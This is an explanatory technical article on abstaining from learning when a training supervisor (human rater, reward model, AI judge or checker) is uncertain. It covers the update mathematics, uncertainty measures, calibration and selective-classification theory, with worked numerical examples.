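# Abstaining from learning when the supervisor is uncertain

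## What it means to skip a doubtful judgement during training

Once a language model has learned to continue text, its developers train it further by having a supervisor judge answers. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers judged good more likely. The supervisor may be a human rater, a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score outputs), an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs) or an automatic checker, such as a program that compares a final number with an answer key.

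Skipping a doubtful judgement, or abstaining from learning, means making no update from a verdict because the supervisor is unsure of it. Supervisors make mistakes, and developers can often tell where mistakes are likely. For example, two raters may disagree, an AI judge may change its preference when the two answers swap places, or a reward model may give both answers nearly the same score. Abstention predates today's chatbots. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019) presented a loss function that let an image classifier abstain on confusing training examples while it continued to learn from the rest.

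### How a verdict becomes an update

The simplest setting is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with answers that a supervisor wrote or approved, and trains the model to reproduce them. For a prompt $x$ and an approved answer $y$, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer, and the sum runs over its tokens, the word pieces that the model writes one at a time. The verdict decides only whether the answer enters the dataset. Once there, a wrong answer gains probability exactly as a right one does. Trainers routinely exclude part of each example from this sum. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how they mask the prompt, so that the model learns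 to write responses and does not learn to predict users' questions. Skipping a doubtful answer takes the same device, applied to the whole answer.

In the second setting the supervisor compares two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Most methods then rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and takes the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 to be

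$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 55% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers fit a reward model to these choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one.

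Each verdict pushes the gap between the two scores with a force equal to the steepness of this loss, $1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, which is small where the reward model already agrees with the verdict and close to 1 where it strongly disagrees. Suppose the reward model puts the better answer 3 points ahead. A correct verdict pushes with a force of about 0.05 and a mistaken one with about 0.95, so one mistake offsets about twenty correct verdicts. If 5% of the verdicts on such pairs are mistaken, the two effects balance at roughly this gap, and the scores reflect the supervisor's error rate as well as the quality of the answers.

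Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It replaces each score by $s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become than under a frozen earlier copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The loss keeps its form:

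$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and Lambert points out that the step is larger when the current model ranks the pair the other way. A mistaken judgement on an easy pair therefore causes a nearly full-sized update to the language model itself.

The third setting is reinforcement learning. Here the model writes the answers during training and the supervisor scores them. The update has the shape

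$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the number $A$, the advantage, says how far to go and with which sign. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the group's:

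$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{SD}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's own reward, $\bar r$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards, and SD is their standard deviation.

Some trainers leave out the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers score alike. But, as Lambert also notes, omitting the division gives less weight to a prompt that the model solves only once in a group, and that success may be exactly what a developer wants the model to learn from.

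Because the advantage is relative, training pushes down an answer with reward 0 if other answers in its group earned 1, so a reward of 0 is not neutral. A doubtful reward on one answer also shifts the group's mean, and so changes the advantage of every other answer. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is why many developers train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. That filter is different from skipping doubtful judgements, since the supervisor may be sure of every verdict the filter removes.

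### Declining to learn and declining to answer

Most of the literature on abstention in machine learning concerns finished models that decline to answer, rather than training that skips doubtful judgements. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work, which goes back to 1970. In the survey, a model returns either a prediction or a rejection symbol. It rejects a case either because the case falls in a region where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and output, or because the case differs too much from anything in the training data. For a language model, the equivalent is saying "I don't know".

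Abstaining from learning and abstaining from answering can each happen without the other. A model whose training run skipped every doubtful judgement may still answer every question with full confidence, because it learned nothing about those cases, including that it should hold back on them. A model that says "I don't know" has usually learned to do so through ordinary updates.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small language model on grade-school math problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and "I don't know" earned nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ points on average, so answering beats abstaining when $\lambda$ is below $p/(1-p)$. The model started at $p = 0.701$, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. With a quarter of that penalty, two runs ended with the model abstaining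 on 1% and 3% of held-out problems. With four times that penalty, two runs ended with it abstaining on at least 99%, and it abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

The checker in this experiment had a reference answer for every problem, and the trainer never skipped a verdict for being uncertain. The final model's abstention came entirely from training updates. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how such a collapse can spread. When answering everything loses points on average, the push towards abstaining on hard questions also affects easy ones, because all questions share parts of the model. They propose training the model to report its confidence on every question, and deciding which answers to withhold only when the model is used.

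### What can be done with a doubtful verdict

Suppose a supervisor marks an answer as correct and is 65% sure. The developer has six options.

| Option | What enters the update |
|---|---|
| Use the verdict | The full push, as if the supervisor were certain |
| Drop it | Nothing |
| Weight it down | The same push at reduced size |
| Score the answer as a failure | A push against the answer |
| Replace the verdict with the learner's own label | A push towards what the model already favours |
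| Ask a better supervisor | Nothing yet, and later a push from the new verdict |

Strictly speaking, skipping a doubtful judgement means dropping it from training. In reinforcement learning, this is usually done by masking, which removes one output, or its whole group, from the update. Dropping can also apply to just one part of the training signal. *VICT* (2026), a method for training AI agents on long tasks, adds corrections from a verifier to an ordinary advantage. When evidence is missing or two options nearly tie, it sets the correction to zero and keeps the ordinary advantage. The threshold for how sure a supervisor must be before a verdict counts is a separate choice with its own rules.

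Confidence weighting falls between using a doubtful judgement in full and dropping it. If a yes-or-no verdict is right with probability $c$, a full update on it moves the model in the right direction with probability $c$ and in the wrong direction with probability $1-c$, so on average it has $2c-1$ times the effect of an update on a verdict known to be right. With $2c-1$ as the weight, a verdict given at 65% confidence counts for 0.3 and one given at 50% counts for zero. This assumes the confidences are calibrated, meaning that about 65% of the verdicts given at 65% confidence are right.

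Using the model's own label takes no extra money or time, and it can give the right answer where the model has become more accurate than its supervisor. But it gives the model no outside evidence, so a mistaken model grows more confident in its mistake. A better supervisor provides outside evidence but takes more money or time. Consulting one on cases chosen because they are uncertain is called querying.

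Scoring a doubtful answer as a failure still trains the model on that answer, though it can look like a cautious way of ignoring it. The update pushes the model away from the answer as strongly as if the supervisor knew the answer was wrong. A pessimistic reward, which subtracts an amount that grows with the uncertainty, is a milder version of the same thing.

When an answer reaches the length limit, the trainer cuts it off before the final line, so the checker has nothing to check and typically returns zero, even if the finished answer would have been right. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for reinforcement learning, warns that penalizing these answers can punish sound reasoning merely for its length. Masking them made training much steadier and improved the results. By contrast, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested several masks and found that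 giving cut-off answers negative advantages worked better. The model used fewer tokens and kept its capacity to improve later in training.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Penalizing unfinished answers teaches the model to finish within the length limit, which a developer may well want. But the penalty applies whether or not the reasoning was sound. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn anything from unfinished answers has to mask them, which excludes them from the loss.

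### Doubt from ignorance and doubt from disagreement

Which option makes sense depends on why the supervisor is unsure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the standard distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the second answer. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is epistemic, and uncertainty from real variability in the outcome is aleatoric. They concede that the difference may not matter to someone who must decide at once. It matters when the decision can wait or further inquiry is possible, as it is for a developer with a doubtful verdict.

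In training, the two kinds of doubt correspond roughly to hard questions and contested ones. A hard question has a right answer that the supervisor often misses, such as whether a long proof contains a subtle error. A contested question is one that informed people disagree about, such as whether a joke about a funeral is in good taste, so more checking does not settle it.

Take a batch of 1,000 judged answers:

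| Kind of case | Answers | Supervisor | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | right 95% of the time | 665 | 35 |
| Hard | 200 | right 65% of the time | 130 | 70 |
| Contested | 100 | raters split 55 to 45 | – | – |

The percentages describe verdicts, not answers, so a verdict that an answer is wrong may well be right. Hard cases make up a fifth of the batch but account for 70 of its 105 mistakes. Dropping them all would remove those mistakes, but also 130 correct verdicts on the questions where the model has most to learn. The last two columns are deliberately blank for the contested cases. If one rater judges each answer, about 45 of the 100 contested verdicts will go against the majority, but these are not mistakes in the same sense as the 70 in the hard cases.

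A single measure of doubt hardly separates these groups. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and reaches 1 for a fair coin, is 0.29 for a 95% verdict, 0.93 for a 65% verdict and 0.99 for a 55–45 split. A rule that drops everything above 0.9 bits therefore drops both the proof and the funeral joke.

The formal definitions do pull them apart. If $Y$ is the uncertain outcome, $D$ the data so far and $J$ a hidden fact about the case, the usual decomposition, averaged over possible data, is

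$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term on the right is the doubt that would remain for someone who knew $J$, and the second is the doubt that knowing $J$ would remove. For a hard case, let $J$ be the right answer. Someone who knows the answer has no doubt left, so all of the doubt is epistemic. For a contested case, let $J$ be the exact split among raters. Someone who knows the split is 55 to 45 still cannot be sure what the next rater will choose.

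*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the learner must predict labels in another region, where the label equals a hidden bit. Even a million more examples from the first region would not reduce the learner's uncertainty about the second, though a single example from the second would remove it. The proof is about a learner's data, but adding more supervisors can plausibly fail in a similar way. If three supervisors are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 72% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, for example by overlooking the same step in a proof they are grading, the majority is still right only 65% of the time.

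Some disagreement among raters can be resolved. Many people treat variation among human raters as irreducible, but *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) points out that it depends partly on the guidelines they receive. Some of the 100 contested answers may divide raters only because the guidelines didn't say whether to judge accuracy or tone. Clearer instructions would turn those into routine cases, or hard ones. For the others, collecting more verdicts would only measure the 55–45 split more precisely.

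## Measuring how unsure the supervisor is

A developer who wants to skip doubtful verdicts first needs to quantify how unsure the supervisor is. Developers commonly use six signals, which differ in the resources they require and the kind of doubt they detect.

| Signal | Extra cost | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between raters | Another paid verdict per extra rater | Hard and contested cases, mixed together |
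| A rater's stated confidence, or a "tie" | A few seconds per verdict | Whatever doubt the rater notices |
| An AI judge's probability of "yes" | None, where the provider reveals it | Both kinds, if the probability is any good |
| Swapping the order of the answers | A second judgement of every pair | Close calls of both kinds |
| Spread of an ensemble of reward models | Several models to train and run | Gaps in the training data |
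| Distance from the training data | One extra pass over that data | Unfamiliar cases |

### Doubt among human raters

The simplest method is to show the same pair of answers to several people and count how many dissent from the majority. The count is rough when there are few raters. Suppose a developer asks three people to judge each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. On a contested pair, where raters in general split 55 to 45, all three will agree 26% of the time, and the developer will keep the pair as if it were settled. On a routine pair, where each rater is right 95% of the time, at least one of the three will dissent 14% of the time, and the developer will discard the pair.

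Individual raters are also inconsistent with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that this inconsistency is biased in particular directions, so it does not simply average out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

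Asking raters how sure they are costs much less than hiring more of them. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test evaluators of AI agents, three people rated each pair and marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Stated confidence is therefore informative, though even raters who were all certain were far from full agreement. A "tie" button also records uncertainty, but less precisely. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, standard reward-model training turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label.

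But raters may not notice their own doubt. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness" to the labelling of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had *not* picked as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

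The setup made swaps hard to catch, since the page showed a single answer without an A or B label, while professional labelling tools often keep both answers in view. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification matched the answer the rater had really picked, so these raters kept some memory of their choice but didn't object. Wu also didn't ask raters how confident they were, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence is worthless, and the figures from *PADMÉ* suggest it has some value. The experiment is evidence against relying on raters to flag their own doubtful labels later, because someone who defends a choice they never made is unlikely to flag it. Developers do better to ask for confidence when raters choose, and to check it against other raters.

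Bad labels of this kind are also hard to spot afterwards. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels at random before training a small reward model, the model's accuracy on test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The effect depends heavily on which labels are flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, the model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs when the flipped labels were for the closest comparisons, and on 23% when they were for the clearest.

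### Doubt in an AI judge

An AI judge that answers a yes-or-no question assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its probability of "yes" is available without extra computation. In practice, this number is often unavailable to users or uninformative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that as of March 2026 Anthropic did not release token probabilities for Claude, and OpenAI hid them whenever its models reasoned before answering. Token probabilities were available for GPT-4.1-mini, but when it wrote its verdicts in a structured format, at least 99.4% of the probabilities on public tests were above 0.999, probably because the judge had already written out its analysis and the final word followed from it.

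Qi and colleagues compare signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5. For three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, token probabilities scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so a developer who dropped the least confident verdicts would have tended to drop the correct ones. On one of the company's in-house checks, however, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities scored 0.91.

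A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tried prompts that request a number from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, which adds only a few tokens. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that earlier research often found such numbers too high or bunched on round values, but they can still be useful. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people 92.8% of the time when its confidence was 5, and about as often as chance when its confidence was 2 or 3.

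A developer can run the judge several times and measure how often its verdicts agree, but this repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed. Qi and colleagues compared a five-sample method with their own, which needs one call and checks whether the steps of the judge's written analysis support its verdict. On matched samples, their method had an AUROC of 0.67 for news summaries and 0.74 for fact-checking, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the five-sample method.

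Typed decision models, a newer kind of judge, return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight of them and found that the median ordinary AI judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per judgement. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that one model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, so a threshold chosen for one confidence signal does not carry over to another.

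In the order-swap test, the developer asks for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, and treats a changed preference as a sign of doubt. The test needs no probabilities. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran it on 1,120 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, a small Qwen model on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%.

A verdict that stays the same when the two responses are swapped can still be unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small judges on 534 pairs with known answers. Verdicts that changed with the order were right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance, and verdicts that stayed the same were right only 60–69% of the time. They also predicted many of the flips from the judge's internal activations during the first judgement, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. Developers might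 be able to skip some of the second judgements this way, but only if they have access to the judge's internals.

Stronger judges change fewer verdicts under this test. Lukassen and colleagues tested five ordinary AI judges of 2026, which changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when the same prompt was sent again. On harder material, verdicts often flip again. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell original machine learning research from versions with a planted flaw, and they often succeeded in only one of the two orders. But in more than 86% of those one-order successes, the more capable models had correctly identified the flaw, so dropping every verdict that flips would also discard those correct answers.

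### Whether the numbers can be trusted

A threshold on confidence makes sense only if the confidences are calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ verdicts into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared error of each confidence $c_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

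$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both, and a judge that always states 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

Three hypothetical judges give the same verdicts, 105 of them wrong, on the 700 routine and 200 hard answers from the earlier batch, but they state different confidences.

| Judge | Confidence on routine cases | Confidence on hard cases | ECE | Brier score |
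|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.088 |
| B | 88.3% | 88.3% | 0 | 0.103 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 0.087 | 0.103 |

Judge C's ECE is $\frac{700}{900} \times 0.04 + \frac{200}{900} \times 0.25 = 0.087$. Judge B is perfectly calibrated because it states its overall accuracy every time, but its confidence doesn't help a developer decide which verdicts to skip. Dropping 200 of B's verdicts at random removes about 23 mistakes, while dropping the 200 least confident verdicts of A or C removes 70 mistakes. A developer can also use some checked examples to correct C's overconfidence, learning to read its 90% as 65%, but no such correction helps with B. Even so, B and C do equally well on the Brier score, which mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart.

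Good calibration on one kind of question may not extend to another. Solar Decide, one of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, had an ECE of 0.03 on maths and science questions but 0.25 on a broad mix of user requests. On contested cases, a judge can have a poor Brier score without being at fault. If raters split 55–45, the best possible forecast of the next rater's choice is 55%, and its expected Brier score is 0.2475, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

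### Doubt in a reward model

When a reward model gives each of two answers about a 50% chance of being preferred, people may split evenly on such pairs, or the model may have learned too little about them. An ensemble helps to tell these cases apart. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons from different starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. If every model gives the first answer a 55% chance, they agree that the pair is close. If half give it 90% and half give it 20%, the average is still 55%, but the models have learned different things, and more data could bring them into agreement.

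Training and running $K$ models takes up to $K$ times as much compute, so developers often train only small scoring heads on one shared language model. Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of the variance. By the formula that Hahami and colleagues use, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five members and still 32% for twenty.

Measuring the spread of a *single* answer's score raises a more basic problem. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that this kind of uncertainty is ill-defined under the Bradley-Terry model. Training on comparisons constrains only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. Add any number $s(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and the gap stays the same:

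$$\big(r(x,y_1) + s(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + s(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Every predicted preference also stays the same, so even unlimited comparisons cannot determine $s(x)$.

Suppose one ensemble member scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. Both give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, so they agree completely. But the standard deviation of each answer's score is 3.5, which looks like serious doubt. If the developer builds an interval of two standard deviations around each average score and takes the largest and smallest gaps those intervals allow, the preference probability ranges from practically 0 to practically 1. Doubt about the gap itself has a clear meaning, because enough comparisons of a given kind determine the gap but not the individual scores.

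A developer can still use an ensemble by measuring the spread of the gaps between scores instead of the spread of the scores themselves. The problem also doesn't apply to reward models trained on absolute ratings, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Training can also constrain the constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models, adds a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, and warns that without it the spread can be misleadingly large. In GRPO the constant cancels anyway, because advantages are relative to the group's average reward.

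Xu and colleagues avoid single scores by training a model that reads both answers together and measures how far the pair lies from its training data:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt and the two answers, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from one extra pass over the training data and is small in directions that the data cover well, so $u$ is close to 1 for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The method needs one model and one run. They trained on 6,766 comparisons and tested on two outside benchmarks, where $u$ was higher than on held-out comparisons from the training dataset and accuracy fell as $u$ rose. They use $u$ to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger judge. However, a pair can look familiar and still be hard. For example, a proof with one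 subtle error resembles many sound proofs, so the error can't be detected from distance alone.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to attach uncertainty to a reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads on a shared language model
- an ensemble of 8 sets of lightweight adjustments to the language model itself
- a DPO-trained model run 20 times with random parts switched off
- a Bayesian linear head, which computes a range of plausible scores from a formula in a single run

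Each method gives every answer an interval of plausible scores, and a verdict counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. With $T$ right verdicts, of which $C_T$ are confident, and $F$ wrong ones, of which $C_F$ are confident, the ranking score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

The score rises when a model is confident in its correct answers and falls when it is confident in its mistakes. For example, a model that gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident on 400 of those and on 40 of its mistakes, scores $0.476 - 0.111 = 0.365$.

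No method was best across all the training datasets and model sizes. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of scoring heads on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model frozen did far better when that model had already been trained to judge answers. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to overconfidence. At the two sizes it examined most closely, every method had an ECE below 0.1, but the smaller model's probabilities clustered near 50%, like the confidence of Judge B, which never changes. The study did not train language models with these rewards, so it does not show whether a higher ranking score leads to better training.

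### Confident and wrong

A threshold can filter out a mistake only if the signal shows doubt about that case. In the batch of 900, 35 of the 105 mistakes are on routine cases where Judge A is 95% sure, so a threshold of 90% keeps all 35. The developer can use the supervisor's confidence to estimate how many such mistakes to expect, but only if the supervisor is calibrated. On the mix of user requests, Solar Decide was miscalibrated, with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 67%. Confidence weighting by $2c-1$ would give a verdict at its average confidence a weight of 0.8, when its accuracy justifies 0.34.

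Some confident mistakes also follow a pattern. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a version rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and many confident verdicts flipped. An invented citation added to the better answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%. Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect sound judgement, since the rewriting may have made answers less clear and some of the citations were implausible. But better-calibrated models were not less biased. The same confident mistake could recur in thousands of training comparisons, each pushing the language model in the same direction.

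A second opinion may not help either. Lukassen and colleagues found that ordinary AI judges and decision models tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. They also cite a study of grading in which ordinary judges repeated about 96% of a decision model's most confident wrong verdicts. Suppose raters and models all mistake length for quality. Then the raters agree and say they are certain, the AI judge gives the longer answer a high probability in both orders, the ensemble's spread is small, and the pair looks like thousands in the training data. If the longer answer is wrong, the verdict favoring it still passes any threshold and enters training at nearly full weight.

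## Choosing which labels to skip

Once a developer has a confidence for each verdict, they must decide which verdicts to leave out of training. The closest theory is selective classification, which deals with finished models that may decline to answer. Most of it carries over to training, but what is lost by skipping a case has to be worked out again. In this literature, a verdict attached to a training example is called a label.

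### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost a classifier 1, a right answer nothing and a rejection $c$. If the most likely answer is right with probability $p_{\max}$, then answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average, while rejecting always costs $c$. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

$$1 - p_{\max} > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_{\max} < 1 - c.$$

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this rule for pattern-recognition systems. If the penalty for rejecting an input is 0.2, the classifier answers only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 80%. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the classifier never rejects an input if the penalty is 0.5 or more.

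Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone. If cases are rejected when their probability of error exceeds $c$, a borderline case would be wrong with probability $c$, so rejecting 100 more such cases removes about $100c$ mistakes. A developer can add up these reductions without checking any answers, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier keeps, and selective risk is the share of mistakes among the cases it keeps. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define both through a selection function $s(x)$, the probability of keeping case $x$:

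$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[s(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)\,s(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[s(x)]}$$

At its simplest, $\ell(x)$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A developer who can't assign a loss to rejection may cap the selective risk and keep as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few mistakes as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule: keep every case whose chance of error is below a threshold, reject every case above it, and, where necessary, choose at random among the cases exactly on it.

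Judge A from the earlier batch is 95% sure of its verdict on each of the 700 routine answers and 65% sure on each of the 200 hard ones, and it is calibrated on both. The last column shows the result for a perfect ranking, which would put every right verdict ahead of every wrong one.

| Coverage | Verdicts kept | Mistakes kept | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 routine, 200 hard | 105 | 11.7% | 11.7% |
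| 90% | 700 routine, 110 hard | about 74 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 78% | 700 routine | 35 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 450 routine | about 23 | 5.0% | 0% |

Below 78% coverage, the risk stops falling because Judge A is equally sure of every routine verdict. A developer who wants at most 8% mistakes would keep all the routine verdicts and a random 78 of the hard ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the shortfall from a perfect ranking the "selective classification gap". In this batch, the gap is 7 percentage points at 90% coverage. The comparison assumes that perfect confidence could avoid every error, so it doesn't suit contested cases.

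If a judge is better calibrated on some kinds of question than on others, the developer can recalibrate each kind separately or, equivalently, set a separate threshold for each. Overall coverage doesn't show how rejections are distributed. In the third row, overall coverage is 78% but coverage of hard cases is zero. Coverage of a minority group's views can also fall to zero while overall coverage stays high.

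### What a skipped label costs

When a finished model rejects a question, someone else usually has to deal with it, and $c$ is the cost of a doctor's time or a call passed to a human agent. During training nobody is waiting for an answer, so the loss from skipping a label is whatever the model would have learned from it, which varies by label. The model learns almost nothing from the ten-thousandth label on simple arithmetic, but everything it ever learns about a rare type of proof may come from a single label.

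A wrong answer to a user does harm directly, but a wrong label is one of thousands, and correct labels on similar cases may outweigh it. This depends on whether the supervisor's mistakes are random, which would also make them easier to analyse.

Suppose clean labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the model must estimate their average $m$ over some kind of answer. The supervisor flips each label at random with probability $1-p$. The average label is then

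$$p\,m + (1-p)(-m) = (2p-1)\,m.$$

The signal $m$ shrinks by the factor $2p-1$, while the variance of the labels stays about the same. An average of $n$ labels has a variance of about $1/n$, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio is about $n(2p-1)^2m^2$, and $n$ doubtful labels are about as informative as $n(2p-1)^2$ clean ones. This approximation is best when $m$ is near zero. When clean labels would nearly all agree, a doubtful label is somewhat less informative than it suggests.

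A label that is right 65% of the time is worth 0.09 of a clean one, so it takes about eleven to replace one clean label. At 95% accuracy, a label is worth 0.81 of a clean one, and at 50% it is worth nothing.

When labels differ in reliability, the developer can weight them. With weights $w_i$ and $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, the whole set is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

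clean labels. The best weights are proportional to $a_i$, and the total is then $\sum_i a_i^2$. This gives the confidence weight $2p-1$ from earlier a second justification. The square comes in because a 65% label carries 0.3 of the signal and then enters the sum at 0.3 of the weight.

In the batch of 1,000, the 700 routine labels are worth $700 \times 0.81 = 567$ clean labels, the 200 hard labels are worth $200 \times 0.09 = 18$, and the 100 contested labels are worth $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. For contested cases, "right" has to mean agreeing with the majority of raters, so the last figure measures only how much we can learn from the labels about which side is larger.

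| What the developer does | Worth of the whole batch | Worth for hard cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 1,000 labels at full weight | 490 | 18 |
| Drops the contested labels | 529 | 18 |
| Drops the contested and hard labels | 567 | 0 |
| Weights each label by $2p-1$ | 586 | 18 |

Using every label at full weight gives the worst total, because the doubtful labels add more noise than signal. Dropping them gives a total only 3% below the best possible one. But the first column applies only if all the labels bear on the same quantity, so that routine cases can substitute for hard ones. When a hard case depends on something that never arises in routine ones, the second column applies, and dropping the doubtful labels removes everything the supervisor said about hard cases. The doubtful labels on hard proofs carry only as much information as eighteen clean labels, but that may be all the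 information the model gets about such proofs.

The formula also gives a threshold for a developer who can only keep or drop labels. Adding a label at full weight helps only if its $2p-1$ is more than about half the average $2p-1$ of the labels already kept. That average is 0.9 for the routine labels, so another label has to be right more than about 72.5% of the time.

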